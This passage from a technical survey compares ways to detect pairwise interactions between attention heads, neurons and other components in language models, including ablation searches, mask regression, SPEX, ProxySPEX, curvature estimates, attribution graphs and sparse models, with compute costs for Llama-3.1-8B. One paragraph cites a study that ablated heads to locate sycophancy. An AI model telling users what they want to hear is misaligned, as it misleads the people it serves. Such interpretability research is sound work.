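Researchers can avoid testing most pairs by making an assumption about which components interact. They can assume that interacting components also have detectable effects when ablated individually, that interactions show up when whole groups of components are ablated, that only a few interactions exist, or that the curvature of the score around the intact model predicts them. Each assumption makes the search faster, but the search misses interactions that violate it.

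### Shortlisting components

The simplest search ablates every component singly, keeps the k components with the largest effects, and ablates only those in pairs. On one prompt this takes

N + k(k − 1)/2

passes. A shortlist of 26 heads, the size of the IOI circuit, has 325 pairs, so the search takes 1,349 passes in Llama-3.1-8B. For neurons, attribution patching can replace the single ablations. A shortlist of 1,000 neurons has 499,500 pairs, slightly fewer than the model has pairs of heads.

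*Gotta Catch them all* (2026) used this approach to study sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear. It ablated 96 heads one at a time, then ablated pairs drawn from the heads that stood out for one form of sycophancy. One important head, L30H7, looked ordinary on all six of the paper's measures of attention and output, so a shortlist based on those measures would have left it out.

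A shortlist based on single effects can leave out both members of a redundant pair, such as the two heads in Conmy and colleagues' toy transformer, whose single effects are both zero. Erramilli similarly proves that if two components both have a gradient of zero, no amount of gradient data can show whether they interact. A less extreme case occurs on IOI in GPT-2 small, where the backup head L10H2 has a single effect of only 0.052 but an interaction of +0.260 with the name movers.

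Testing each of the 26 listed heads with every other head in the model would catch such partners. This takes 26,273 pair tests in Llama-3.1-8B, a twentieth of the full number, and misses a pair only when neither head is on the list. Ranking heads by restoration as well as ablation also helps, but about doubles the compute needed for the ranking. In the toy transformer, restoring either head when both are ablated raises the output from 0 to 1, so both heads are listed. The combined ranking still misses a head if other heads compensate for its ablation in the intact run and restoring it alone has no effect in the contrasting run.

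### Testing groups, then splitting them

Another search starts with two groups of components, A and B, and ablates them separately and together. Expanding the three effects gives

I(A,B) = Δ(A and B) − Δ(A) − Δ(B) = sum of I(i,j) for every i in A and j in B + terms for triples and larger sets

Interactions within A contribute to both Δ(A and B) and Δ(A), so they cancel in I(A,B), as do interactions within B. If I(A,B) is close to zero, the researcher skips every pair between the two groups. Otherwise, the researcher splits A into halves and measures the interaction of one half with B. If interactions among three or more components are negligible, subtracting this result from I(A,B) gives the interaction of the other half with B.

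With the 32 attention layers of Llama-3.1-8B as groups, the first stage takes 32 single-group runs and 496 joint runs. If groups A and B interact, each split of A takes two more runs, one with half of A ablated and one with both that half and B ablated. Five splits of each group reduce the two sets of 32 heads to one pair, so finding a single interacting pair takes 20 further runs. Pairs of heads within the same layer, which make up 3% of all pairs, need a separate test.

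Erramilli's ablations of the name movers, backup heads and negative name movers in GPT-2 small amount to the first stage of such a search. Dividing each interaction by the number of head pairs it covers shows where splitting would be most useful:

| Groups | Head pairs | Interaction under mean ablation, per pair |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers and negative name movers | 6 | 0.305 |
| Name movers and backups | 24 | 0.045 |
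| Backups and negative name movers | 16 | 0.031 |

Erramilli stopped at the groups and does not attribute the largest interaction to any particular pair.

Positive and negative interactions can cancel within a group. For example, head L8H6 has an interaction of −0.50 with L5H5 and +0.63 with L10H7. If L5H5 and L10H7 were in the same group, L8H6 would appear to have an interaction of only +0.13 with the group, and the search might discard both pairs. Repeating the first stage with a different random grouping makes this less likely.

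Ablating a large group can also break the model. If ablating A alone reduces accuracy to zero, also ablating B cannot lower it further. Then Δ(A and B) equals Δ(A), and I(A,B) equals −Δ(B), so A appears to interact with every group whose ablation changes accuracy. In Llama-3.1-8B, this would happen on school mathematics problems with any group containing a head as essential as L1H29.

### Fitting pair terms to masks

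The regression that recovers single effects from random masks can include pairs too. Each pair gets its own column, with a 1 wherever a mask ablates both members. For a mask that ablates heads 2, 5 and 9, the equation becomes

change in score = x₂ + x₅ + x₉ + x₂,₅ + x₂,₉ + x₅,₉ + ε

Here x₂,₅ is −I(2,5), because x measures a change in the score and I is defined from drops.

If only k terms are large, the number of masks needed is still roughly proportional to k × log(number of candidates/k). Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads and 523,776 pairs of heads, which makes 524,800 candidates. For 20 large terms, the formula gives about 204, compared with 79 when the candidates are single heads only, so including the pairs multiplies the number of masks by only 2.6. Multiplying 204 by the constant of almost 3 from Erramilli's artificial system gives about 600 masks.

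That system had 64 components, so there were 64 single terms and 2,016 pair terms. Erramilli made four of the 2,080 terms nonzero: two single effects, one interaction between components with no gradient of their own, and one pair that imitated redundancy. The fitting method, orthogonal matching pursuit, repeatedly adds the column that best explains the remaining error and refits all the terms chosen so far. It had to explain 95% of the variation on new masks and find at least 99% of the true pairs. It first did both with 64 masks when the interventions were smaller and 72 when they were larger, whereas testing every pair would take 2,016 tests. Methods without pair columns explained less than half the variation even with 256 masks.

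Locating a pair was easier than measuring its interaction. With 96 masks and the larger interventions, the method could both identify the right pairs and accurately predict the effects of new masks up to a certain noise level. At four times that level, it still identified the right pairs.

A language model is a harder case because its masks have to be small. If each mask ablates a share ρ of the heads, a given pair is missing together in a share ρ² of the masks. With 600 masks of 5%, that is 1.5 masks per pair on average, and about a fifth of the pairs never occur together. Ten joint ablations per pair would take

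10/ρ² = 10/0.05² = 4,000 masks

which is still 130 times fewer runs than testing every pair. At 2% the number rises to 25,000. The artificial system could not break down under large masks, since its response was exactly quadratic.

If two components always appear in the same masks, their pair column is identical to their two single columns, so the data cannot separate the interaction from the single effects. A model limited to single and pair effects can also produce false pairs when the real interaction involves three or more components. Aghilar and colleagues prove that, for a toy system with only a three-way interaction, some standard interaction scores are zero for every pair, while others spread the three-way effect over the pairs as values of +1/4 or −1/4.

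### SPEX: decoding interactions

A regression needs a column for every candidate, which is impossible for the 105 billion neuron pairs of Llama-3.1-8B. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) avoids listing the candidates. It was developed to find interacting words in a prompt, but the mathematics is the same for model components.

SPEX rewrites the score as a Fourier transform over masks. If a mask ablates the set S, then

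score = sum over all sets T of (−1)^|S∩T| × F(T)

where |S∩T| is the number of members of T that the mask ablates. Each term changes sign whenever the mask ablates one more member of T. Putting the four runs that define I(i,j) into this formula cancels every T that does not contain both i and j. If no larger sets interact, this leaves I(i,j) = −4F({i,j}).

The algorithm finds the large terms as follows:

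1. Draw eight random masks and combine them in all 2⁸ = 256 ways, ablating a component when an odd number of the chosen masks contain it. Run the model on each combination.
2. Take the Fourier transform of the 256 scores. This adds up the terms F(T) in 256 bins. If few terms are large, most of the large ones have no other large term in their bin.
3. Repeat the 256 runs with a fixed set of components switched in every mask, from kept to ablated or the reverse. A bin changes sign if its T contains an odd number of the switched components.
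4. Work out T from the pattern of sign changes over several such repeats.
5. Subtract the terms found so far and look again. Three independent sets of starting masks help to separate terms that share a bin in one of them.

Switching one component at a time would take N repeats. SPEX instead chooses the switched sets from an error-correcting code, the kind that lets a receiver reconstruct a message despite errors in transmission. About t × log₂(N) repeats are then enough to identify any T with up to t members. The total is

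C × 2^b × t × log₂(N)

runs. Kang and colleagues set C = 3, b = 8 and t = 5, which gives 38,400 runs for 1,024 heads. That is about 14 times fewer than testing every pair, and it also covers interactions among up to five heads. For the 458,752 neurons the formula gives only about 72,000, provided that 256 bins are enough to separate the large terms.

On inputs too long for methods that list every interaction, SPEX predicted the model's output on unseen masks up to 20% better than methods that ignore interactions. SPEX fails if many terms are large, because they collide in the bins. The masks are a greater obstacle for circuit analysis, because each one removes about half the components. A prompt can remain partly readable with half its words missing, but a language model with half its heads ablated is unlikely to perform the task at all. Kang and colleagues tested SPEX by masking inputs,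 so their results do not show that it would work on all the heads of a model.

### ProxySPEX: fitting trees

*ProxySPEX* needs fewer runs because it assumes that large interactions contain smaller ones. For example, if heads A, B and C interact as a triple, some of the pairs among them should also have large terms. To test this, the paper ran SPEX on 20 examples each from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. For each of the largest terms, it removed one member at a time and checked whether the remaining set also had one of the largest terms. On average, more than 80% of the remaining sets did.

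The method draws random masks, runs the model on them, and fits gradient-boosted trees to the scores. Each of these small decision trees is trained on the errors left by the earlier ones. A tree represents an interaction between heads A and B if it splits on A and then splits on B only where A is ablated. An exact formula converts the fitted trees into Fourier terms. In the paper's tests, about 200 terms preserved nearly all the accuracy.

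A redundant pair of heads, A and B, satisfies the assumption even though ablating either one alone has no effect. When the masks ablate each head half the time, ablating A lowers the score whenever B is also ablated, so A has an effect on average and a tree can find it. Trees predict poorly when a large interaction is not accompanied by smaller terms, as they did in a simulation that contained only ten random five-way interactions.

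As a rule of thumb, ProxySPEX uses α × N × log₂(N) masks, with α between 2 and 8 in the tests. On the two tasks above, it matched the accuracy of SPEX with about a tenth of the runs, but the two formulas do not give that ratio at every size. For 1,024 heads, for example, ProxySPEX would take 20,000 to 82,000 runs, compared with 38,400 for SPEX at its standard setting.

On small sets of components, neither method takes fewer runs than testing every pair. The paper's experiment on attention heads used 5,000 masks for 96 heads, which took about 2.5 hours on one H100. Testing all 4,560 pairs of those heads directly would have taken fewer runs, although it would have measured interactions only with all the other heads intact. At α = 8, the formula gives fewer runs than testing every pair only when there are more than about 110 components.

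### Reading interactions from curvature

The Hessian-vector product (HVP) that corrects single effects can also measure interactions. The leading part of an interaction is the cross term in the second-order expansion of the score. Let δ(i) be the change that ablation makes to component i, and let H(i,j) hold the second derivatives with respect to components i and j. Since I measures drops, the cross term enters with a minus sign:

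I(i,j) ≈ −δ(i)ᵀH(i,j)δ(j)

For the earlier toy score a × b, both changes are −1 and the mixed second derivative is 1, which gives the correct interaction of −1.

One HVP supplies this estimate for component i and every possible partner:

1. Run the clean prompt forwards and backwards to get the gradient for every component, and keep the record of that computation.
2. Multiply the gradient at component i by δ(i) to get a single number.
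3. Differentiate that number with respect to the activations of all components. The result at component j is H(j,i)δ(i).
4. Multiply the result at each j by δ(j) and reverse the sign.

Repeating steps 2 to 4 for every i takes N HVPs and gives the whole matrix of local pair interactions. At the ratio of 15 ablations per HVP that Zhang, Zheng and Wang measured in Qwen3-8B, 1,024 HVPs take as long as about 15,000 ablations, and there are 34 times as many head pairs as that. The advantage is far greater for neurons: on one prompt, the matrix for Llama-3.1-8B would take about 7 GPU-hours, compared with 113,000 for exact pair ablations. The researcher would have to discard most entries as they are computed, because storing one value for every pair takes about 420 gigabytes in 32-bit precision.

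Measuring these terms requires at most n HVPs, because step 3 returns a result for every component at once. The multiplications in step 4 scale as n², but they take very little compute. Zhang and Wang write that the measurement would require on the order of n² HVPs, which would be right if each HVP yielded the interaction of only one pair.

If few pairs interact, fewer than N HVPs are enough. Each HVP can change several components together, and sparse recovery can separate their contributions. In Erramilli's 64-component system, along with one backward pass for the single effects, 12 such HVPs met both targets for the smaller interventions and 24 met them for the larger ones. However, if each HVP takes as long as 15 ablations, they take as long as 180 and 360 runs, more than the 64 and 72 masks that met the same targets. HVPs save more when the researcher wants the whole matrix.

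### Where local curvature goes wrong

The formula uses the curvature at the intact model, but an ablation can move the activations far from their values in that model. The redundant heads in the toy transformer are an extreme case: their interaction is 1, but every first and second derivative is zero in the intact model. Erramilli's test used a quadratic function, which has the same curvature everywhere, so it could not reveal this problem.

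Another error arises when one component feeds the other. The formula treats ablating j as adding a fixed change to its activation, but a real ablation replaces the activation, which ablating i may already have changed. Suppose A outputs 1, B copies it, and the score is B's output. Ablating A, B or both lowers the score from 1 to 0, so the interaction is −1, but every second derivative is zero. The leading part of the missing term is the gradient at j times the change that ablating i causes in j's activation. Ablating i once and recording all later activations gives that change for every j.

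A researcher can also avoid second derivatives by ablating component i and using attribution patching to estimate the effect of every other component. Subtracting the intact model's estimates then shows roughly how each one interacts with i. This takes about as much compute as three forward passes for each i, or about 3,100 for all the head pairs in Llama-3.1-8B. The method handles the copying example correctly, but saturated attention can make either set of estimates wrong.

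Integrated Hessians, a method by Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, accounts for changing curvature by averaging it over many points between the original and replacement values. As Zhang and Wang explain, the method is designed to divide credit among interacting features, not to reproduce the effect of an ablation. If the curvature is constant, the method's weights give the curvature term a coefficient of 1/4, while the coefficient in the expansion is 1/2. The scores therefore need rescaling before researchers can compare them with measured interactions.

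The averaging also removes much of the saving. The finest grid that Zhang and Wang tested was 5 × 5, which takes 25 HVPs per head, or 25,600 HVPs for 1,024 heads. At the ratio above, that takes as long as 384,000 ablations. Ablating all 523,776 pairs would take only about a third longer and would have no approximation error.

Averaging does not help with the toy transformer's ReLU, because its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the corner, where it is undefined. Current language models mostly use smooth activation functions instead.

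### What a second derivative requires

Computing an HVP requires software that can differentiate the backward pass. Zhang and Wang used PyTorch with an option that records the backward pass as it runs, and kept gradients in 32-bit precision. Some fast attention routines provide only a first derivative, so researchers may have to switch to a slower implementation.

The GPU must also hold the intermediate results of both passes until the second derivative is finished. This is manageable for a 15-token prompt. But with 1,000 tokens, the attention weights of all 1,024 heads take about 4 gigabytes in 32-bit precision, and the calculation needs several arrays of that size. The extra memory also limits how many HVPs can run in parallel.

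The table compares the searches for the heads of Llama-3.1-8B on one prompt:

| Search | Cost | For 1,024 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair | N(N − 1)/2 | 523,776 passes |
| 26 listed heads, paired with one another | N + k(k − 1)/2 | 1,349 passes |
| 26 listed heads, paired with every head | N + k(N − k) + k(k − 1)/2 | 27,297 passes |
| Groups, by layer | g(g + 1)/2, plus splitting | 528 passes, plus 20 per interacting pair |
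| Regression on 5% masks | 10/ρ² | 4,000 passes |
| SPEX | C × 2^b × t × log₂(N) | 38,400 passes |
| ProxySPEX | α × N × log₂(N) | 20,480 to 81,920 passes |
| Attribution patching after each ablation | about 3N | about 3,100 pass equivalents |
| One HVP per head | N HVPs | time of about 15,000 ablations |

### Noise and false positives

Interactions are harder to measure than single effects, because each one combines four scores:

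I(i,j) = score without i + score without j − score without both − intact score

If each score has independent noise with standard deviation σ, the interaction has noise of 2σ, compared with 1.4σ for a single effect. Interactions are also often smaller than single effects. Measuring an interaction a fifth the size of a single effect with the same relative precision takes 50 times as many prompts.

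Using the same prompts and replacement values in all four runs removes much of the noise, because whatever affects all four scores equally cancels. If every pair of scores has a correlation of r, the variance of the interaction estimate falls from 4σ² to 4σ²(1 − r), a tenfold reduction at r = 0.9. Aghilar and colleagues prove that, in general, the variance falls when the covariances between scores from runs that differ in one component add up to more than the covariances for the two opposite pairs (intact with both ablated, and i ablated with j ablated). They checked this condition on artificial systems, not on a language model.

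Testing every pair also produces many false positives. A test at the 5% level gives a false positive in 5% of the cases where there is no interaction, so if none of the 523,776 head pairs in Llama-3.1-8B interacted, about 26,000 would still appear to. Dividing the 5% by the number of tests keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5%, but an interaction then has to be about 5.3 times its standard error to be detected, instead of 2. Detecting an interaction of the same size therefore takes about seven times as many prompts.

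Retesting takes less computation. Testing the 26,000 reported pairs on new prompts, again at the 5% level, would leave about 1,300 false positives, and a third round would leave about 65. The two extra rounds add only about 5% to the number of runs. Each round also misses some real interactions. If a test detects a real interaction 80% of the time, only about half of them survive all three rounds. The size of an interaction should also be measured on new prompts, because the largest measured values tend to be ones that noise has exaggerated.

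*Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) is similarly cautious with a small number of tests. It ablated attention heads and selected MLP units in several medical language models, separately and together. In AlphaMed-8B, the joint effect was 24% smaller than the sum of the separate effects. The interactions in the other models were much smaller, and the paper does not interpret them because it did not replicate the measurements. The AlphaMed-8B result is also a single measurement.

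Interactions estimated by regression need to be checked on new masks as well as new prompts. If two components are ablated in the same masks, a false term can fit every prompt as well as the true one. Some masks, preferably with different combinations of components, can be set aside before fitting and used to check whether the pair term improves predictions. Erramilli tested this approach by giving an irrelevant component the same pattern as a real one in the training masks. Testing on independent masks identified the false component, but the experiment did not include the harder case of a false pair that mimics a true pair.

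On IOI, Erramilli also tried 200 ways of choosing which masks to hold out. Adding the interaction between name movers and negative name movers improved the predictions in all 200, and adding the one between name movers and backups improved them in 199. The interaction between backups and negative name movers helped in only 154, and its average improvement was indistinguishable from zero, even though ablating both groups completely gives a clear interaction of about 0.5. Testing on held-out masks can therefore miss a real interaction if few of those masks contain the combination that reveals it.

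## Does a different description of the model reduce the number of ablations?

The searches described so far use a fixed set of components. Describing the same model in different units changes both N and how the components interact, so a good description can leave far fewer pairs to test. But finding that description also takes compute, and some methods replace the original model with one that may work differently.

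### How the choice of units creates interactions

Erramilli demonstrated the effect with Tracr, a tool that compiles small programs into transformers. The program detects "A then B" by checking whether the previous token is A and the current token is B. The compiled model stores the result of each check separately, and also stores whether the whole pattern is present.

An additive model predicts the output perfectly if the units include the detector. If the units are only the two facts, it explains about half the variation in the detector, or all of it once the product of the two facts is added.

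The same difference appears in ablations. Let x and y each equal 1 when the corresponding fact holds, so the detector equals x × y. The pair interaction between x and y is −1, as with the earlier toy score a × b. Ablating the detector itself has an effect of 1 and takes a single ablation, with no pair to test.

Erramilli also checked that the output depends on the detector, using two versions of the program. He ablated the detector just before the output, then rebuilt it from the two facts and wrote it back. The table shows how much of the variation in the output the model still got right (R²):

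| State of the detector | Numeric version | True/false version |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ablated | −0.05 | −0.51 |
| Rebuilt from the two facts, additive | about 0.55 | about 0.55 |
| Rebuilt with their product | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The −0.51 is an artefact of zero ablation, because it sets "true" and "false" to zero together, which never happens in a normal run.

Including the detector moves the interaction to an earlier step, where the model computes the detector from the two facts. Explaining that step still requires accounting for the pair. Tracr also labels its detectors, whereas researchers have to find them in a trained model.

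### Attribution graphs

One way to find such units is to train a transcoder, a network that imitates an MLP using a large set of features, of which only a few are active at any token. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used transcoders to draw attribution graphs of an 18-layer language model. The nodes of such a graph are features, input tokens and output logits, and each edge gives the direct effect of one node on another. The procedure, which *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) sets out in detail, is:

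1. Run the prompt and replace each MLP with its transcoder plus an error term, the difference between their outputs. The replacement then matches the original model exactly, but only on this prompt.
2. Fix all attention weights and normalisation divisors at their values from this run. Everything between one feature and the next is now linear.
3. Run a backward pass from one target feature or logit. This gives the direct effect of every earlier node on the target.
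4. Repeat for the other targets, then remove weak nodes and edges.

For two features, the direct effect is

edge weight = f · J · g

where f is the vector that the source adds to the residual stream, g is the direction that the target reads, and J is the fixed linear map between them.

These steps involve no ablation. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) kept the 4,096 most influential features for each prompt, then the smallest graph that preserved 80% of node influence and 95% of edge influence. Running one backward pass from each of 4,096 features takes as much compute as about 8,200 forward passes, while ablating every pair of them would take 8.4 million forward passes.

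Edge weights can help predict pair interactions, although an edge weight is not itself a pair interaction. Suppose two features each add 1 to the input of a third, which is active only when its input exceeds 1.5. Ablating either source or both deactivates the target, so the two sources have a negative interaction. A researcher can work this out from the two edge weights and the threshold if the ablations leave the attention weights unchanged.

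### Explaining attention

Real ablations often change the attention weights, and the original graphs do not show why a head attends where it does. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph for Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku had a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction "Sally", without showing why the model attended to that word.

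Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill this gap by splitting each attention score into pairs of features. Before the softmax, the score is

score = sum over i and j of q(i)ᵀ W k(j)

where q(i) is the contribution of feature i at the position doing the attending, k(j) is that of feature j at the position it attends to, and W combines the head's query and key matrices. Further terms cover biases and whatever the features fail to reconstruct.

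Each term in this sum is a pair interaction with its sign reversed. Removing a feature deletes every term that contains it, so adding the separate effects of removing i and j counts their shared term twice, while removing both deletes it only once. Multiplication therefore gives the exact interaction in the attention score without another run of the model. It does not give the interaction in the final output, because the softmax makes each position's weight depend on the scores of the others and later layers are nonlinear.

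In the "Sally" example, the important heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues tested this by removing the "name of aunt or uncle" feature from the key side of selected heads, the model predicted generic aunt names. They had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10% of all heads. They needed fewer than half as many when they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, which suggests that other heads normally compensate, an effect that a graph with fixed attention would miss.

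### Where the cost goes

Training the replacement adds the most compute. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) found that training cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several later layers, took too much compute for OLMo-7B, so they used GPT-2 instead. At the time, the largest model with a publicly available cross-layer transcoder had about 2 billion parameters. A trained transcoder can be reused for any number of prompts, so the training compute matters less to someone who studies many behaviours.

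Another problem is that the error terms, which make the replacement exact, have no interpretation and change with every prompt. Kamath and colleagues also had to determine which heads carry each edge, and the number of possible routes through the heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. They avoided this growth by training a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. Two alternatives accumulated so much error that error terms dominated the graphs. The drawback of the method they chose is that effects through the MLPs are no longer linear.

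Researchers also need to test the graph by intervening on the model. *circuit-tracer*, an open-source tool that draws these graphs, lets them set a feature to any value and rerun the model. If pruning leaves 50 features, testing each takes 50 runs and testing every pair takes 1,225.

A description that held for every prompt would avoid the need to draw a new graph for each one, but it can be enormous. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* rewrites a one-layer transformer as direct weights between tokens, positions, features and logits, which turns 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million weights. Removing the 70% with the least effect on the output raised the loss, a measure of prediction error, by only 0.01 nats. However, a weight's size was a poor guide to its importance. For example, the largest weight from the token "IN" to an output favoured "utions", which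 never follows "IN" in the training data. Ablating a weight shows accurately whether it helps, but ablating every weight takes a lot of compute.

### Training the model to be sparse

A researcher can also train the model itself to use fewer connections instead of building a replacement. Draye and colleagues gave every attention link between two tokens a gate that is either open or closed. They trained GPT-2 and OLMo-7B to close as many gates as possible while keeping the prediction loss near its original value. In GPT-2, only 0.22% of the links stayed open, and the loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. In OLMo-7B, 0.44% stayed open, and the loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29.

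The effect on circuits was measured by ranking heads by single ablations and keeping the fewest that preserved 90% of the logit difference. On a prompt that repeats a string of letters, the original GPT-2 needed 61 heads and the sparse version needed 9. The number of pairs of heads within the circuit fell from 1,830 to 36.

That was an unusually favourable case. On the other tasks, including IOI and date completion, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads, so the number of pairs fell by a factor of about 2 to 20. The original model may also need fewer than 61 heads, since a search that accounted for interactions might find a smaller circuit.

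Sparse attention also makes attribution graphs faster to analyse. A closed gate contributes exactly zero, so analysis can skip it. In GPT-2, the time needed to work out which heads carry a graph's edges fell from several hours to several minutes. The MLPs remained as dense as before, so sparse attention does not reduce the number of neuron pairs.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, made the weights themselves sparse. They trained small models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They then used learned masks to find the smallest circuit for each of 20 simple tasks. On average, the circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those of dense models with the same prediction loss.

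One circuit selects a single or double quotation mark to close a string. It has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and a node is as small as one neuron or one channel of an attention head. A researcher can therefore test all 66 pairs of nodes, or even all 4,096 combinations. Other circuits were less clear-cut. The circuit that tracks how deeply a list is nested has 7 nodes in its simplest form, but this count excludes 11 attention channels and 48 neurons that Gao and colleagues judged redundant.

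These sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability, which can cancel the saving from smaller circuits. A circuit with 16 times fewer edges has about 256 times fewer pairs of edges to test, but each test takes 100 to 1,000 times as much compute. The circuits are easier to understand, but testing every pair may take no less compute in total.

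Gao and colleagues also could not scale their sparse models beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters without losing interpretability, and they do not expect such models to match the most capable dense ones.

### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

Parameter decomposition keeps the original model and splits its weight matrices into simpler pieces. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each matrix as a sum of pieces that each read one direction and write one direction. For every token, a second network predicts which pieces the model needs. Training requires that the others can be ablated in any combination without changing the output. If this requirement were met perfectly, the unneeded pieces would have no individual effects and no interactions with one another, so they would not need to be tested by ablation.

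The method does the ablations during training. At each step, it runs the model with random masks and with masks chosen by gradient search to do as much damage as possible. Bushnaq and colleagues used it to split a four-layer model with 67 million parameters into 38,912 pieces, of which 9,972 were in use. Processing a token required 205 of them on average.

The pieces can also merge components that would otherwise interact. Several heads in one layer attend to recent tokens, so if one head is ablated, the others still attend to them. A single piece of the layer's query matrix spans these heads, and ablating it greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in all of them.

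The requirement was only partly met. Keeping just the needed pieces raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.94, which the original model had reached after 11.8% of its training. A 20-step search for damaging masks produced a KL divergence of 0.83 from the original model, and a 160-step search produced 25.3, compared with about 67 for setting every weight matrix to zero. So some combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces have very large joint effects. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a decomposition need not withstand every such attack, but given these results, we can't assume that the interactions are zero.

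Larger models are harder to decompose. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tried the same method on one weight matrix of Qwen-3-8B. They showed a language model five text examples, four of which activated the same piece, and asked it to pick the odd one out. It succeeded 22% of the time, barely above the 20% expected by chance. When the pieces came from their own method, ASPD, it succeeded 57% of the time.

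ASPD links each piece of a matrix to one feature of the model's activations. For one matrix with 36,864 pieces and as many features, measuring every link by intervention would involve 1.36 billion combinations at every training step. Cao and colleagues avoid this by using the same number to switch both a piece and its feature on or off. They still used 2 billion tokens of training text for that matrix. The only whole model they decomposed was GPT-2 small, which yielded 442,368 pieces.

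The number of possible pairs thus depends heavily on the description:

| Components | N | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Heads in the letter-copying circuit, original GPT-2 | 61 | 1,830 |
| Heads in the same circuit after sparse post-training | 9 | 36 |
| Nodes in the quotation-mark circuit | 12 | 66 |
| Pieces needed at one token, 67-million-parameter model | 205 | 20,910 |
| All pieces in use, same model | 9,972 | 49.7 million |
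| All pieces of GPT-2 small under ASPD | 442,368 | 9.8 × 10¹⁰ |

The finest description of GPT-2 small has almost as many pairs of units as Llama-3.1-8B has pairs of neurons. Finer units reduce the number of ablations only if few of them matter for a given behaviour and the researcher can tell which ones without ablating them all.

### Tracing a single forward pass

*Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) introduces UNPACK, a method that needs no training, gradients or ablations. UNPACK records one forward pass and works backwards from the predicted token. At each attention head, it divides credit for the prediction among the positions the head attended to, then among the earlier components that contributed to the queries, keys and values there. At each MLP, it divides the credit among the neurons, then among the components that activated them.

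On IOI in GPT-2 small, UNPACK recovered the three main connections between groups of heads that Wang and colleagues found by path patching. The expected heads appeared in at least 95% of traces, with a median rank of 3 or better. But to get these rankings, the researchers had to know whether to filter for queries, keys or values. Without that filter, early heads and MLPs can rank highly simply because many paths pass through them.

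An analysis that needs only one forward pass still takes more compute than the pass itself, because the number of scores to calculate grows with the square of the number of layers. The largest model tested had 6.9 billion parameters, and models above 10 billion may need further shortcuts.

A trace also shows only what the model did on one run, and a head such as L11H2 reverses its role only when a researcher ablates the name movers. UNPACK can suggest which pairs of heads are connected, but measuring how they compensate for each other still requires disabling them.

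### Does the simpler model work like the original?

A transcoder can predict an MLP's output accurately while computing it in a different way. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) warns that such a transcoder may fail on unfamiliar inputs. It describes a possible remedy, Jacobian matching, which trains the transcoder to match the MLP's derivatives as well as its outputs. The two then respond similarly to small input changes, but not necessarily to changes as large as an ablation.

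Gao and colleagues tried to link a weight-sparse model explicitly to a dense one by training the sparse model together with "bridges", maps that translate its activations into those of the dense model and back. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other type. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Both results suggest that the models share some signals, but they are not evidence that the models combine those signals in the same way.

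Sparse post-training could remove the redundancy that pairwise analysis is meant to detect. It rewards the model for closing attention links that it can do without, and a backup head may contribute little while the main heads are working. Finding no interaction in the sparse model would then be weak evidence that the original has none.

Checking the 9-head copying circuit against the original GPT-2 would take little compute. Both models have the same layout of heads, so the same nine heads can be ablated in the original, singly and in pairs, with 45 runs per prompt plus the intact run. But the check would cover only a small part of the original's mechanism. By the same ranking method, it took 61 of the original's heads to reach 90% of the logit difference, so even its nine strongest heads fall short of that level.

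## What has pairwise analysis achieved in models with billions of parameters?

Researchers have measured interactions in models with up to 9 billion parameters, but only among small sets of components. Some conclude that adding up the components' individual effects is accurate enough, while others find that interactions matter. These conclusions conflict less than they appear to, because the studies used different tasks, scores, components and sizes of intervention.

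### All the heads in three layers of Llama-3.1-8B

The broadest test is in *ProxySPEX*, which fitted interactions among the 96 heads of three adjacent layers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It did this separately for layers 1–3, 14–16 and 30–32 (counting from one). The procedure for each group of layers was:

1. Draw 5,000 random masks, each of which sets about half the 96 heads to zero.
2. In each layer, multiply the outputs of the remaining heads by 32 and divide by the number remaining, so that their total stays roughly the same size.
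3. Record the model's accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about US history.
4. Fit decision trees to the 5,000 scores and convert them into terms for single heads, pairs and larger sets.
5. Use the fitted terms to choose which heads to keep, and test the pruned model on another 111 questions.

The three groups of layers contain 13,680 pairs of heads. At one forward pass per question, their masks took 1.8 million passes.

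Interactions made up a larger share of the fitted effects in later layers, mainly because of interactions between heads in the same layer. At every pruning level tested, models pruned using interactions kept more accuracy than those pruned by single effects alone or by taking the best of 5,000 random selections.

A toy example shows why pair terms help with pruning. Suppose the score is 1 if either head A or head B is present, plus 0.1 if head C is present. When masks remove each head half the time, the average effect is 0.5 for A and B and 0.1 for C. If only two heads can be kept, pruning with an additive model would keep A and B, which score 1.0. Pruning with a model that includes the interaction between A and B would keep C and one of the other two, which score 1.1.

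The rescaling in step 2 may have inflated the interactions within layers. In a layer of four heads where only head A contributes, ablating head B strengthens A's output by a third but has no effect once A is ablated, so A and B appear to interact although B does nothing. The rescaling rule was the same at every depth, so it does not obviously explain why interactions grew in later layers. The test set was also small, with 111 questions, so an accuracy near 70% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, although comparing the methods on the same questions removes some of that noise.

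### Interactions against a simpler search

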